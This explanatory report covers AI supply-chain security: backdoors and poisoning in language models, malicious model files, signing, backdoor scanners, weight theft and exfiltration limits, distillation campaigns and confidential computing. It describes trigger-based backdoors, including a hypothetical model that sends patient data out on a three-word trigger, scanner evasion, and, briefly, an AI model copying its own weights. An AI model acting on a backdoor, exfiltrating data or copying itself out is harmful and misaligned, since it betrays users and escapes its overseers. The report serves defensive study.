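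Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of model size. They planted comments that favoured one brand over another, with no trigger. In their smallest model, of 65 million weights, the poison raised the preference for that brand by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. In a model of 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuning reduced the effect from 19.0 points to 2.6. The results may differ because clean conversations can correct a general bias but rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the triggered behaviour. Graf and colleagues also trained larger models on more text, while Hu and colleagues did not. Neither experiment went beyond 4 billion weights.

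An attacker can also poison the fine-tuning data, which requires access to a developer's suppliers or staff. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made an attack succeed more than 90% of the time. Preference training on clean data then deactivated the backdoor. But in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor added gradually still worked more than 60% of the time after safety training, while the same training erased a version added all at once. A developer therefore can't assume that later training will remove a backdoor.

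### Model files that run code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from ordinary malware in a model's files. The malware can run as soon as someone loads the model, before the model produces any output.

The risk in model files comes from formats such as pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list, put these numbers in it, pass it to this function". Python follows these instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that calls a function of their choice, including one that runs commands on the computer.

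The safetensors format avoids this by storing only data. The file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers. The loader copies them into memory without running any code from the file. The format does not protect against poisoned weights, or against malicious code in the Python programs that some models need alongside their weights.

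Model-sharing sites scan pickle files for malware. Hugging Face's scanner uses lists of allowed and forbidden operations, which *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes as inherently incomplete. *ShadowPickle* (2026) tested open-source scanners on 3,000 synthetic malicious models of three types. The scanners missed about 41% of two types and 63% of the third. When the attacker adapted the third type to evade the scanners, they caught none of it. One scanner also flagged 54 of 3,000 popular models that the test treated as harmless.

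Opening a dataset can also run a stranger's code, because some datasets come with a loader, a small program that downloads and arranges the data. The malicious dataset in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used such a loader, along with a configuration template that the platform's software executed. It is safer to accept only plain tables, or to run loaders on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

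### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the hospital can check its download by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published. This catches damaged downloads and some substituted files. But an intruder who controls the download page can replace both the file and the published hash.

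A digital signature solves this problem by linking the hash to the developer's identity.

1. The developer computes the hash of every file in the model and signs the list with a private key.
2. The hospital computes the hashes of its own copy and compares them with the list.
3. It uses the developer's public key to check the signature.
4. It checks that the key belongs to the developer it meant to trust.

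An attacker could sign a malicious model with their own key, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* has the user specify the signer's expected identity. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared tool for signing and verifying models in any format. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard.

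A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the key's owner signed them, but not that they are harmless. It gives no protection if an attacker steals the key, or poisons the training data before the developer signs. It also does not cover a copy compressed by rounding the weights, because the compressed files have different hashes.

A provenance record lists what went into a model, such as its datasets, base model and training software. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes making these records tamper-proof, and SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025) also describes signatures for datasets. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, a hospital can check whether its model was trained on it. But a signed record can still be wrong if the developer entered inaccurate information.

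### Filtering the data

Filters have to catch nearly all poisoned documents because an attacker can plant more than the attack needs. If an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter catches 99% of them, 250 still get through. Hu and colleagues' best attack was also hard to recognise because it used ordinary-looking prose and a trigger that occurs in normal work.

Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting a page's text, or giving less weight to pages that let anyone post. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with suspicion. In Graf and colleagues' tests, having a model rewrite the training text removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands.

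### Searching the weights for backdoors

A hospital that downloads a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it activates.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message. The model often responds with memorised training examples, and backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned ones.
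2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these responses.
3. It tries each piece as a possible trigger and measures whether the model's output becomes unusually predictable and the model pays less attention to the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates greatly changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would get the same result about a quarter of the time.

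False alarms matter because most models are probably clean. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors, and a scanner catches 88% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. Their alternative trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts where the two still differ. The difference was 204 standard deviations above normal for a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, but only 7 for one that required two conditions at once.

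*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a model's weight changes with those of clean models. It detected every backdoor in its tests but at first wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models trained with different settings, and a correction removed both errors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, so it needs no access to the weights. It found a trigger in 2.16% of tries and raised a false alarm in 0.17% of tries on clean models. If each try independently had these chances, 100 tries would detect about 89% of backdoored models but wrongly flag about 16% of clean ones.

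Defenders can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple detectors that monitor a model's internal activity distinguished prompts with triggers from normal ones almost perfectly, but it tested them on backdoors it had planted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that detectors of this kind worked less well on complex triggers.

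### A signed model that is still poisoned

Suppose a reputable company fine-tunes a model to help hospitals search notes and send messages. A contractor hides 90 poisoned examples among the 24,500 used for fine-tuning. The poisoned examples teach the model to send patient data to an outside address whenever a request contains a certain combination of three ordinary words. The company does not notice, signs the model and publishes it. A hospital then downloads the model and checks the file.

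| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | All match | The files are the ones the company signed |
| Signature | Valid | The signature comes from the company's key |
| Provenance record | Complete and accurate | The company used the listed datasets |
| File format | safetensors | Loading the weights runs no hidden code |
| Standard benchmark | Normal score | The model works well without the trigger |

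A model can be poisoned even when every test result is correct and its benchmark score is normal. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored models lost less than 1% on a standard conversation test. Triggers of two or three words activated the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, while ordinary requests activated it at most about 0.3% of the time.

A backdoor scan might find the problem. If it doesn't, blocking messages to unapproved addresses would still stop the transfer. Such limits on actions also help against prompt injection, and Hu and colleagues recommend them against backdoors too. If someone later discovers the contractor's examples, the signature and provenance record help the company identify every affected release, and each hospital can check whether it has one.

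## Protecting model weights from theft

When a company licenses its model to a hospital, someone could steal the weights from the hospital's copy as well as the company's. Copying weights costs almost nothing, even though producing them is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only suitable computers and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), and may be able to infer the architecture from the stolen files. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

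If a model's weights are stolen, the owner cannot recall the copy, see what the thief does with it or stop the thief from removing its safety training. RAND cites leaked models from Meta and Mistral, at least one of which was among the strongest available when it leaked.

Weights are still easier to protect than some other parts of an AI system. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not a terabyte of numbers, and few people who use a model need to read its weights directly.

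### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It then listed 38 attack vectors (methods that could help someone steal weights) in nine categories.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a zero-day |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
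| Undermining access control | 4 | Using a backdoor in a login product |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training a model on another model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier |
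| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND lists 38 attack methods, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real organisations. Some are cheap. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Fifteen of the methods involve physical access, suppliers or people, so a company that protects only its network remains exposed to many of them.

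The experts also rated how feasible each method was for different attackers. They largely agreed about ordinary cyberattacks and less capable attackers, but they agreed much less about what the strongest states can do. Their ratings apply to a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the risk. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

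### Five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of that class. Each level adds measures to those of the level below. In the table, the measures for SL1 to SL4 come from RAND, and the measure for SL5 comes from the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

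| Level | Attackers it should stop | A representative measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Logins that require more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
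| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections |

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, the defender must assume the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a zero-day. RAND therefore recommends two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

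RAND's security levels are rough benchmarks. RAND does not offer them as a certification scheme, and a company could adopt every listed measure and still configure one badly.

### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

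The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Thiergart and colleagues set out 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. The controls specify what SL5 requires beyond NIST's general catalogue of security controls.

The first version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as turning an ordinary data centre into a windowless, shielded enclosure or having a manufacturer design a secure AI chip. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. That is possible only if the buildings, chips and trained staff already exist.

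Under the draft, a laboratory develops and runs its most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Separate groups of machines on this network, called Weight Enclaves, handle the weights. The rooms are shielded against electromagnetic signals, have entrances with interlocking doors, and contain no wireless devices. The AI chips should keep the weights hidden even from the computers that host the chips.

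### Copies, interfaces and people

Every copy of the weights needs protection, so a laboratory can reduce its risk by keeping fewer copies. RAND recommends storing the weights on a small number of monitored systems. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a May talk on data centres and model weights, that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

Most staff can work without access to the weight files. For example, someone who tests a model needs its answers, which can come from a small program that loads the weights, accepts prompts and returns text. The less this program can do, the fewer opportunities it gives an attacker. In a Weight Enclave, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers can still try out new code, including code written by AI models, elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

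Two-person control requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action, such as moving the weights. A laboratory can enforce this by splitting a decryption key so that neither person can use their part alone. If an attacker could bribe 1 in 100 employees, the chance that both people in a randomly chosen pair could be bribed would be about 1 in 10,000. The risk is higher if the two know each other and collude, so NIST suggests rotating the duty.

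An insider programme is meant to identify risky employees before they do harm. The draft defines five sensitivity levels for staff. People with the most access undergo interviews, reference checks and intensive monitoring, and at least two of them must be present whenever anyone is in a protected room. The draft also counts an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the laboratory as a kind of insider, but has no specific measures against this yet.

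Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to find a foreign state's recruits. Governments may have to share information or provide new legal powers. Laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely companies can monitor their staff.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Large models, such as one with 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes) of weights, are slow to steal if the defender limits the bandwidth of the outgoing connection. A hardware device can enforce this limit even when an intruder controls the software.

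- At 1 gigabit per second, which is 125 million bytes per second, copying them takes 10¹² / (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabyte per second, it takes 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

An intruder could finish the first transfer overnight. The second gives the security team more than a week to notice.

Compression shortens these times. If each weight takes up 16 bits, an intruder can round it to 4 bits and transfer only a quarter as much data. The rounded model is usually somewhat worse but still useful.

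| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | Rounded to 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

An intruder can wait, or send the data slowly enough to resemble normal traffic. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. However, the model may be outdated by the time the last piece arrives. Extra copies speed up the theft, because an intruder who has broken into ten enclaves holding the same model can take a tenth from each and finish ten times sooner.

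The defence also depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs the laboratory needs to send out. A public service producing 100 billion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, would send out 400 gigabytes a day, or 4.6 megabytes per second on average. If the limit allowed this much traffic, an intruder who used all of it could take 1 terabyte in two and a half days. The defence therefore suits internal research better than a popular chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

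The limit could also prevent a laboratory from training one model across several sites. Weight Enclaves in different buildings are not allowed to connect directly over a network, so the laboratory would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. The draft leaves open whether such training would be practical.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also learn from a model without breaking in, by asking it questions. Model extraction, in the strict sense, means trying to calculate the weights from the answers. For example, a tiny model might turn an input x into ax + b, where a and b are its secret weights. If it answers 2 for an input of 0 and 5 for an input of 1, then b = 2 and a = 3, so two questions reveal the whole model. A large language model combines billions of weights in much more complicated ways, which makes full recovery by this method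 impractical.

Distillation trains a different model to imitate the answers.

1. The attacker sends the stronger model many prompts and saves its answers.
2. The attacker's own model, called the student, reads each prompt and predicts the answer one token at a time.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token the stronger model wrote.

If the answer consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the training minimises −Σ log p(tᵢ), where p(tᵢ) is the probability the student model assigns to token tᵢ given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Some sources, including Lawfare, call this model extraction too.

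Someone who copies a model's weights gets the exact model, including abilities that its owner has never offered to the public. Distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers, produces an imitation that covers the kinds of prompts the attacker sent, and the attacker still has to train and run it. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent distillation, because the company sells those answers.

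Distillation is a normal way for companies to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to competitors distilling models without permission, and warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

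In June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of a larger campaign to extract Claude's responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the alleged campaign involved almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo that accused mostly China-based groups of using proxy accounts to avoid detection. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies in a joint advisory and argued that distillation was the core of these companies' model development.

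The public evidence for that last claim is weaker than the evidence that the campaigns took place. Anthropic says it linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Outsiders cannot check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges also does not show how much they improved the resulting models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

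The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

How far this conduct departs from ordinary business is also disputed. Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China, while Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

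### Detecting distillation

A single distillation prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning, can look harmless. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic also looks for accounts that share payment methods or send requests at coordinated times, and for prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step.

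Limits on each account have little effect on a large network of accounts. In the campaign attributed to Alibaba, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Resellers make detection harder by mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and they replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. One reseller network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

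When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions one illicit distillation case that involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare records with one another and with cloud providers, since a distillation campaign may spread its requests across several services. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that those answers are less useful for training. This could harm legitimate customers who are wrongly flagged. For example, a hospital that sends thousands of similar prompts about patient notes might receive worse answers without knowing it.

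### Protecting ideas

A competitor may also want to know how a laboratory trains its models. In July 2026, RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors and defines five security levels for insights.

Algorithmic insights can save a thief a great deal of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress halves the computation three times, to one eighth.

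Insights are harder to contain than weights because they are small and spread out. They may be in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, and a researcher can pass one on in a short conversation. Even with transfers limited to 1 megabyte per second, a one-kilobyte description would take only a thousandth of a second to send. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered leaks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

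The main defence is compartmentalisation, giving each person and system access only to the parts they need. At the lower security levels, this mostly extends common practices in large companies. The two highest levels could require isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory can choose different levels for its weights and its insights, but protecting the insights also requires protecting the weights, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

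### How secure are the laboratories?

Outsiders cannot easily tell which level a laboratory has reached. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that this information was not public and informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. An engineer had recently left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

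Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reviewed safety frameworks from 2025, when companies' published commitments were modest. Google DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their security since then. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the 2026 draft standard, but this does not commit their companies to follow it.

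### Should laboratories aim for SL5?

Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to help make SL5 available before anyone urgently needs it. Nevo argues that companies are unlikely to invest enough themselves because they bear only part of the damage. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that do not.

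Thiergart adds that security would matter even if China had equally good models, because each side could try to sabotage the other's. The risk would be greatest once AI does much of the research on new AI, when losing even a few weeks might be decisive. SL5 would be more practical then if laboratories used their best models mainly for internal research, since less data would have to leave the protected network.

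One objection is that SL5 would slow research too much. Thiergart accepts that government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much to be practical, that security clearances take too long and that few leading engineers want to move to remote data centres. Building the facilities without using them immediately would postpone the disruption to research but not the construction costs, which Nevo puts at tens of billions of dollars for full-scale facilities.

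Others may doubt that any organisation can resist a state that makes attacking it a top priority. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The draft standard itself says SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such an operation. Thiergart replies that strong security can still make an attack much more expensive. The case for SL3 and SL4 seems firmer, because their measures also stop criminals and insiders, whose attacks require far fewer resources than a top-priority state operation.

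Security measures cannot keep the weights of an open-weight model secret, because its developer has already published them. If an open model matches a protected one after a year, theft protection has limited access to that capability for at most a year. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on patients' notes may still need to protect the resulting weights, because the model can reveal what those notes contain.

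## Running models inside protected hardware

Ordinary encryption leaves both the hospital's notes and the model's weights readable in a machine's memory while the model is using them. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), they could be read there by the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among customers), another customer, or someone with physical access.

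A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to protect a running program and its data from other software on the machine and from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) found TDX much easier to use than SGX, but TDX users have to trust an entire operating system instead of a small library.

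### A patient note, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a summary of a patient's note. The model belongs to a company, and the machine belongs to a cloud provider.

1. At start-up, the processor loads the server software into a protected virtual machine and computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Suppose the measurement is 5d2e. If someone adds a line that saves every prompt, the measurement changes, say to b017.
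2. The processor encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext.
3. The hospital sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, and the processor signs an attestation report that contains the measurement, the new public key and the hospital's number. The number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
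4. The hospital's computer checks the signature against certificates that lead back to the chip maker. It also checks that the measurement is 5d2e, the value for the software the hospital has approved.
5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the note and sends it with the note's key, which it has locked with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can open the note.
6. The model writes the summary, and the virtual machine encrypts it for the hospital before sending it out.

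The model company can protect its weights in the same way. It stores them encrypted on the provider's disks and releases the key only to a virtual machine whose measurement it has approved. If the TEE works, the company never sees the note, the hospital never gets the weights, and the provider sees neither.

### What the hospital and the company must trust

Anyone who relies on protected hardware has to trust the chip maker, which issues the certificates used to verify the hardware's attestation reports. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) describes differences in how Intel and AMD manage their signing keys, but both companies' certificate chains end at the manufacturer. A manufacturer that certified a fake chip could make an unprotected machine look genuine.

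They also have to trust the software. Like a signature on a model file, a measurement cannot show that a program is harmless. If the model company kept its server software secret, the hospital would know only that the machine was running something with the measurement 5d2e. To rule out that the software secretly keeps a copy of each note, the hospital or an expert it trusts has to inspect the software and confirm that it produces that measurement.

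Finally, someone has to check the report. If the hospital leaves this to a service run by the cloud provider, it is trusting the provider to vouch for itself.

### Adding graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protection has to cover them as well as the main processor. In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the GPU starts in a protected state and exchanges encrypted data and commands with the main processor. The GPU also produces its own attestation report. A client has to check the reports from both processors, because otherwise the operator could pair a protected main processor with an unprotected GPU and read the client's data there.

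A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange intermediate results while they process each token. These results can reveal the text being processed, so NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the connections between them too.

### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The arithmetic was hardly slower, but each command from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One 9-billion-weight model needed about 185 commands per step, which added 185 × 12 ≈ 2,200 microseconds to a step that normally took 4,500, so the model generated a third fewer tokens per second. Bundling the commands so that the processor sends only a few removes most of this delay.

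| Test | Hardware | Model | Fewer tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 GPU | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | 1 B200 GPU | Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | 4 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | 8 B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 3% |
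| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 GPU | Llama2 7B | 4–8% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processor without a GPU | Llama2 7B | About 5–11% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger slowdowns on a single H100: throughput fell by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. Differences in software and workloads probably explain the gap between these results and the 4–8% figure for the same type of GPU, so a hospital would have to test its own system.

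Protection also adds relatively high overhead to the hospital's task, because the model reads a long note and writes a short summary. On eight B200s, protection reduced performance by 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens in response to 1,024, but by only 1% to 4% when it wrote 2,048. Chrapek and colleagues also ran a complete RAG pipeline, including its database, inside TEEs, and performance fell by about 7%.

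Protection slows training more because the GPUs communicate constantly. On eight B200s, each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights and 11% longer for a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights for each token. With the 41-billion-weight model, switching to 8-bit numbers, which speeds up ordinary training in some settings, increased the slowdown from protection to 24%.

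### Compared with homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the chip, but it is still far slower for language models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted 128-token prompt on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Themis, an open-source system built by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), took 366.4 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100.

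Without encryption, reading the prompt takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 8 billion × 128 ≈ 2 trillion operations. An H100 can do this in roughly a hundredth of a second, so homomorphic encryption makes the task thousands of times slower. By comparison, a TEE with standard software increased the time per token by about 50% to 65% in Asad and Grunseid's test of Qwen3-8B.

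These times cover only reading the prompt. To write an answer, a model has to repeat many steps for each new token, including softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) showed that combining two encryption schemes could cut the time for one softmax over 1,024 values from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds.

The two methods also protect different things. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds the weights in readable form, so the model company would have to run the server itself or trust the cloud provider with the weights. The system assumes an honest-but-curious server and does not prove that the server used the right model. An attestation report can cover both the program and the weights if the measurement includes both.

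### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the service cannot use end-to-end encryption because the model needs to read the request. The service ran only on servers with Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple extended it to Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs.

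The phone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, and only if their software matches an entry in a public log. Nobody can delete a log entry undetected. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they delete each request after answering it. Google runs a comparable service, Private AI Compute, but plans to give it a memory that follows users across devices (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*).

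Outsiders can check several parts of Apple's service:

- They can download the software for every production release and compare its measurement with the log.
- They can run that software in a simulated server on a Mac and look for flaws, for which Apple pays rewards.
- They can read some of the source code, though Apple publishes only a security-critical subset.
- They can read quarterly reports by an independent auditor on how Apple sets up and protects the servers. Apple notes that these audits do not assess the AI services themselves.

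This is much more than most cloud services allow, but outsiders still depend on Apple. Apple writes the phone software that checks the servers, and it may publish a release up to 90 days after adding it to the log. Phones could therefore trust software that nobody outside Apple has yet examined.

Outside inspection has already found a serious flaw. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes how one of its researchers used Apple's simulated server to find a bug in the program that sets up a server when it starts. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect operational data to an outside machine. In the published source code, a function that should have checked part of the configuration was empty. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

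### Leaks around the enclosure

A trusted execution environment (TEE) does not fix flaws in the software it protects. A hospital's AI assistant running inside one can still follow instructions planted in a letter, and its attestation report will be valid because the software has not changed.

Protected software also has to communicate with the outside. If the hospital's notes sit encrypted on an ordinary disk, the virtual machine has to request them through the provider's system, so the provider can see which files it reads. The provider could then try the attacks that recover keywords from encrypted search. Oblivious RAM can hide the access pattern but adds much more traffic. The length and timing of requests and answers may also reveal information.

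Side channels are leaks through a computation's behavior, such as its timing or memory use. NVIDIA turns off precise timers and detailed performance monitoring in confidential mode to reduce such leaks. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

Encrypted memory can leak information because current server TEEs always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. Suppose a program checks four patients for HIV and writes each result to the same address. An observer sees the ciphertexts 9f, 21, 9f and 9f. Patients 1, 3 and 4 must have the same result and patient 2 the other, so an observer who knows patient 1's result knows all four.

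Mixing in a number that changes with every write would prevent this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's consumer version of SGX did so, but that Intel discontinued it partly because it performed poorly. Changing the server chips would require new encryption hardware, so the paper describes waiting for a fix as unrealistic.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small device, called an interposer, between a server's memory and its processor. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on machines with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on the newer DDR5 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). The device costs less than $1,000.

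Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same physical location, which lets the attacker bypass the protection. TEE.fail records the encrypted traffic and uses repeated ciphertexts to work out secrets, including the keys that sign attestation reports.

A stolen signing key can do more damage than one stolen note. Its holder can produce valid reports for an unprotected machine, so the hospital's check in step 4 would succeed and the hospital would send its note to a machine the attacker can read. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection by running AI workloads outside a TEE while passing the attestation check.

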